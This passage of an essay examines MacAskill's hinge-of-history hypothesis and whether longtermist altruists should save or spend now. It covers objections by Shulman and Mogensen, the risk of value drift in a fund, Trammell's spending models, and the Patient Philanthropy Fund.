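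Carl Shulman answered with an example. Suppose that people at the hinge can influence 10^60 future people and that their descendants simulate them 10^50 times. People in a less important period can influence 10^55 and appear in 10^42 simulations. The simulated people can affect only their own lives. Which period matters more depends on what we are evaluating:

| | Hinge | Less important period |
|---|---|---|
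| Future people the original can influence | 10^60 | 10^55 |
| Simulated copies | 10^50 | 10^42 |
| Expected influence of a single act | 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Influence of a policy that every copy follows | about 10^60 | about 10^55 |

The expected influence of a single act is the original's influence multiplied by the chance of being the original, which is about 1 in 10^50 at the hinge and 1 in 10^42 in the other period. By this measure, an act in the less important period has a thousand times as much expected influence. But if everyone in the same apparent situation will choose alike, the original is certain to be among them, and their choice at the hinge has 100,000 times as much influence. Shulman reasoned in this second way, though he allowed that the result might change if simulations were so numerous that they contained most of the value in history.

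Another commenter noted that the single-act ranking depends on combining the self-sampling assumption with a decision theory that counts only what your own act causes. The self-indication assumption reverses the ranking, because it makes a world more probable in proportion to the number of copies of you it contains, and this cancels the smaller chance of being the original. MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption, so he has reason to side with Shulman here. He left the simulation argument out of the chapter.

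### MacAskill's later views and recent progress in AI

In the January 2020 interview, MacAskill repeated his estimate of 0.1% to 1% and said that it already took account of our being early, the small population and similar facts. Wiblin thought this too low and guessed that people might eventually settle on something like 10%. MacAskill had lowered a different estimate, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from 20% to 1%. He had reached 20% by deferring to others, particularly Toby Ord, and 1% by trying to work it out himself. He complained that many prominent researchers no longer relied on Bostrom's original arguments about AI, and that nobody had yet set out the newer ones in enough depth. He also said that perhaps his most important update of the past year was to take the option of passing resources on far more seriously than before.

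MacAskill's later work focuses more on how quickly things may change. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compared society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may one day set. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI able to speed up research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. Neither claim is a new estimate of how likely the hinge of history hypothesis is. He had already accepted in the chapter that change is unusually fast today, and he still thought the hypothesis unlikely.

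MacAskill's complaint that the evidence was only informal argument is now out of date for one part of the case, the claim that very powerful AI is close. Some forecasts now extrapolate long-run trends. One report, cited by Karnofsky, extrapolated the historical acceleration of economic growth and projected explosive growth by 2043–2065, though he warned against putting too much weight on it. AI systems are also observably far more capable in late 2026 than they were in 2019. But we would see much the same progress whether or not advanced AI goes on to lock in anyone's values, so the Bayes factor for lock-in is close to 1. Progress in AI is also little evidence that altruists can do more good with a unit of resources now than their successors could in some later century.

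## Whether later people are better placed, and whether to save for them

MacAskill also has a positive reason to think that altruists in later centuries will do more good than we can, and it doesn't depend on the prior. He calls it the inductive argument. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Comparable people have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown.
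2. We should expect knowledge and opportunities to keep growing.
3. So we should expect the people to whom we can pass resources to be more influential than we are.

To support the first premise, MacAskill asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600, who would have believed that witches cause storms and that straw produces mice. This person would never have heard of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes, and couldn't have done anything about them. MacAskill thinks we should prefer that such a person pass money on to us rather than try to do good with it directly.

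The comparison with 1970 is closer, because people could already foresee some risks from new technology. But scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics, which asks how to compare futures containing different numbers of people, became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984. MacAskill doubts that, without that work, anyone would reliably have put existential risk ahead of other causes.

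MacAskill considers moral progress the most important difference from 1600, when most people accepted slavery and torture. The case for saving for later people depends on their values being better than ours, not just different. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he grants that the Victorians might have preferred to promote their own values badly rather than give their money to people who would promote other values well. Someone who thinks that what is good depends on their own attitudes could have the same preference today. They might still save, but in a foundation bound to their present values. MacAskill leans towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, which later people may know better. A commenter replied that anyone who gives 20% credence to a view that privileges our present values should give nearly 20% to this being a hinge period.

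The second premise is easier to accept. MacAskill can list questions we know we haven't answered, such as how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value and how likely civilisation is to recover from a great disaster. He doesn't conclude that we should wait forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits has less future left to influence. If AI does a century's research in a few years, as he and Moorhouse later argued it could, the wait might be short, and we may be the better-informed people ourselves in a decade or two.

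### Why earlier may have been better

Carl Shulman disputed the first premise. MacAskill had written that even a few decades ago, a longtermist wouldn't have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Shulman replied that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers of computing had discussed AI and global disaster, and that people in the early 20th century already feared engineered plagues. MacAskill withdrew the claim as "at least too strong, and probably just wrong". He still wasn't sure that he would have picked out AI if he had lived in the 1950s, noting that the Foresight Institute, a group of idealistic futurists, had concentrated on nanotechnology in the late 1980s.

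MacAskill's chapter credits Turing with foreseeing the risk from AI but says there was little anyone could do about it decades ago. Shulman had disputed this too, as he thought that people could have developed much more of the theory of AI alignment and that better arms control could have done far more about biological weapons.

Shulman next objected that a person's influence depends on how many others are already doing the same work, because MacAskill's measure concerns the effect of one extra unit of resources. Founding a field such as AI safety does far more good per person than enlarging it by 1% once it exists. Shulman therefore found it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than today for an altruist to work directly on long-run risks. He also expected the growth of longtermism to reduce what each additional longtermist can achieve.

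MacAskill strongly agreed about new fields, but replied that we should expect more opportunities to found them in future. He thought the best time to act would be when people know a great deal but care very little about the distant future. He conceded that people care very little about it now, which counts in favour of our own influence.

Shulman added that small populations and pre-emption both strongly favour early times. Pre-emption means that an early extinction or lock-in rules out a later one. If extinction or lock-in has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the chance that neither has happened after a million years is less than 1 in 10^434.

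MacAskill called these powerful arguments and said he should have included them. But he pointed out that being part of a small population doesn't help people who don't know what to do. If nobody can predictably affect the distant future until there are computers the size of solar systems, the most influential people will live then, however large the population is. Shulman answered that he was talking about expected influence. A lottery ticket isn't a good investment just because it may turn out to be worth millions.

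Shulman's argument seems stronger on this point, at least for the very distant future. Over the next century or two, populations may not grow much, and it is less clear whether gains in knowledge will outweigh crowding.

Shulman also used the low prior to argue against saving, making much the same argument about early investors that Shlegeris made later. If this argument is right, the prior gives MacAskill no reason to prefer saving to spending, and he has to rely on how fast money and knowledge grow.

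Saving may be right even while influence is falling, as long as money grows faster than influence falls. At a return of 5% a year, money grows about 130-fold in a century. Ignoring losses and diminishing returns, someone who waits that long does more good unless a dollar will then do less than about 1/130 as much good as it does today. MacAskill added that saving could be right even if influence falls faster than money grows, since influence might rise again later and a fund could wait for that.

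### Whose beliefs count, and what counts as investing

An inductive argument that later people will be more influential needs evidence that influence has risen over time, but Mogensen points out that MacAskill mostly compares past people with us. MacAskill says little to show that people in 1600, for example, were more influential than those before them. His comparisons mainly support the claim that we are unusually influential relative to everyone so far, and his own way of setting priors makes that very improbable.

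Mogensen also finds it unclear whose beliefs determine the "expected good" of a past act. MacAskill says the probabilities are ours. But we know many things people in 1600 didn't, so by our estimates they had excellent options that they couldn't recognise. Their ignorance made them less likely to choose the best option, but it didn't make that option any worse. The same is true of their moral mistakes, because MacAskill measures the good that people *could* do.

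Mogensen suggests a repair, which he credits to a referee and Ben Eggleston. We imagine that the person in 1600 had tried to do as much good as possible through direct spending. We use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and our own to judge how good it would have been. This fits MacAskill's examples, though it gives the person a rather odd aim.

The distinction between direct spending and investment is harder to repair. MacAskill counts increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Yet he also says that people in 1600 had few good opportunities, except perhaps to shape the values of the time, including through religious institutions, which suggests that changing values is direct spending. Mogensen asks why MacAskill draws the line where he does. If investing means using resources for the sake of some distant time, which is the natural definition, then everything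 a longtermist does to improve the far future is investment, and the question of whether to invest no longer arises.

Mogensen's last objection matters most for deciding whether to save. Suppose that direct spending and investment have always been equally good, and that each could do ten times as much good in 1970 as in 1600. The improvement in direct spending would then be no reason to save, because investment would have improved by just as much. MacAskill needs evidence about the gap between the two, and Mogensen thinks he gives evidence only about direct spending.

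MacAskill has a partial answer. He asked whether we would want money in 1600 to have been spent then or passed on to us, which does compare the two options at a single date. If passing it on was better in 1600, in 1920 and in 1970, perhaps it is better now. But in asking this, he assumes that the money would have reached us.

### What a fund would gain and lose

At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If a fund's returns exceed world economic growth by one percentage point a year, its share of the world economy grows about sevenfold over the same period. The smaller figure is the better guide if good opportunities become more expensive as the world gets richer. MacAskill argues that if civilisation could last for billions of years, a delay of a few centuries loses only a tiny part of the future.

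But the fund may fail. In the comments on the post, MacAskill said that a small fund could earn at least 2% a year and that its yearly risk of seizure or other loss should be lower than that. A commenter was surprised that seizure seemed to be the main worry and thought that keeping the fund's values intact would be much harder. Limited data on individuals suggested that, over five years, people drifted from their values at a rate of 11% a year in one group and 18% a year in another. The commenter guessed that charities keep to their founding values for about a decade after their founders leave.

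If influence stays constant and money earns 5%, saving pays in expectation as long as the yearly chance of losing everything is below about 4.8%. A fund with that level of risk lasts 21 years on average, about twice the commenter's guess for charities. The result is very sensitive to the rate of loss:

| Yearly chance of losing everything | Expected value after 200 years at a 5% return |
|---|---|
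| 0% | about 17,000 times the original sum |
| 2% | about 300 times |
| 11% | about a millionth |

The figures for individuals aren't a good estimate for a fund designed to last, and the commenter expected people's drift to slow over time. MacAskill replied that his 2% already included bad value drift, and that effective altruists could do better than most foundations by writing precise values into a constitution and choosing successors with great care. Benjamin Franklin, by contrast, left money for loans to apprentices starting businesses, a purpose that depended on the economy of his day. The commenter answered that religious groups with explicit creeds and planned successions had done much the same and still drifted. Getting below 2% would mean cutting losses to about a tenth of those at earlier institutions, which the commenter thought unlikely but not implausible.

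The precise constitution also fits badly with the inductive argument. If the main reason to save is that later people will understand morality better, the fund should leave them free to revise its values. MacAskill noted that the later managers of long-lived foundations often seem to understand the right thing to do better than the founders did. But the more freedom later managers have, the harder it is to tell moral progress from the drift that the constitution was meant to prevent.

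Greg Lewis doubted that later people would recognise a critical moment, so he thought even a 1% signal might justify spending immediately. He also noted that some opportunities depend on earlier ones. If the risk of extinction is 1% this century and 10% next century, we should spend somewhat more on this century's risk than those figures suggest, because nobody can deal with next century's risk unless we survive this one.

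Shulman thought the movement was saving more than the post suggested. Small donors held most of their wealth as future earnings, and large ones such as Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, were investing the vast majority of their assets. Counting the resources of people who hadn't yet joined, he guessed that the movement was spending 1–2% of its resources a year, or less. Much of that spending went to building fields, which is a kind of investment. MacAskill agreed that the movement was mainly investing, but attributed this to practical constraints rather than a plan for spreading donations over time.

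MacAskill makes no "immediate claim" in the post about what to do. He says that saving and movement-building look more promising if we aren't at the hinge, and that research in social science and moral philosophy might too. The mixed strategy he favoured in the thread fits this. He goes further in the chapter, where he offers his conclusion as part of an argument that impartial altruists "should generally be investing their resources". He does not say in any of these passages that every longtermist should stop giving now.

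### How much to spend each year

The chapter builds on work by Philip Trammell, an economist also at the Global Priorities Institute. His *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) studies how donors should divide their money between present and future projects. In the basic model, as MacAskill describes it, the expected good done at a given time depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly returns diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities available. MacAskill uses "influence" to mean this scale factor.

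Diminishing returns make it unwise to spend everything at once, even at a very good time. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a 2020 Forum post, gives the best schedule when opportunities stay equally good, and credits this version of the formula to Trammell. For a fund that starts with one unit of money, spending at time t should be

c(t) = [(rη − r + δ) / η] × e^((r − δ)t/η)

where r is the rate of return, η measures how quickly returns diminish, and δ is the rate at which the donor discounts later good. The part in square brackets is the share of the fund to spend each year. MacAskill puts the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in into δ, so Shulman's point about pre-emption counts here rather than as part of influence.

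If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, then η = 1 and the share is δ. A donor who discounts later good by 1% a year should spend 1% of the fund a year, whatever the interest rate. An 11% yearly chance of losing the whole fund would add about 11 percentage points to that share. The disputed rate of value drift therefore affects how much a donor should spend now.

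Whether a donor should save also depends on the other donors. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models a shared cause in which some funders care less about later benefits than others do. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. In *The case for ignoring the world's current…*, Trammell roughly estimated that a perfectly patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one ordinary donor of the same size should start spending after about fifty years. For a cause as broad as raising human consumption, the wait might be a thousand years. The fund would probably fail before then, but he thought waiting would still maximise expected welfare.

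### The fund, and donors in 2025 and 2026

Trammell's research inspired the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which was launched in 2021 with $1 million by Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that encourages entrepreneurs to promise part of their profits to charity. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, it will become independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page lists about $3.25 million invested and describes the fund as an emergency reserve for humanity, which may wait decades or centuries for the right moment. Trammell sits on its management committee. The fund gives away less than 1% a year to practice grantmaking, and in September 2025 it granted $5,393 to METR, which measures how quickly AI systems are improving. Because the fund is tiny compared with what longtermists give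 each year, it does more to test whether an institution can stay patient than to change how the movement spends.

Donors still disagree about whether to wait before giving. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* argues against investing $10 billion for a century, since poor people who received it today could invest it themselves and, at 7% a year, end up with the same $8.68 trillion. This is a good objection to saving on behalf of the poor, but not to saving for people who don't exist yet, because they can't invest anything. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* argues for waiting, but leaves open whether its argument covers existential risk, because there is no simple model or finding on how the cost of reducing that risk changes over time.

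By late 2025, some donors were more concerned with the next few years than with the next few centuries. Many employees of the AI company Anthropic were becoming rich and planned to give to causes linked to effective altruism. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) concluded that a donation would probably do much more good in the next few months than in a few years, when the new money had arrived. This is Shulman's crowding argument on a short timescale. If the good done by an extra dollar halves in three years, savings must earn about 26% a year to do as much good as giving now.

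The expected money may not come. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, from the same month, describes how the movement was just getting used to having far more to spend in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In the 2019 thread, a commenter had called the chance of such a crash in altruistic funding an important reason to save, because savers could then support work that others had to abandon.
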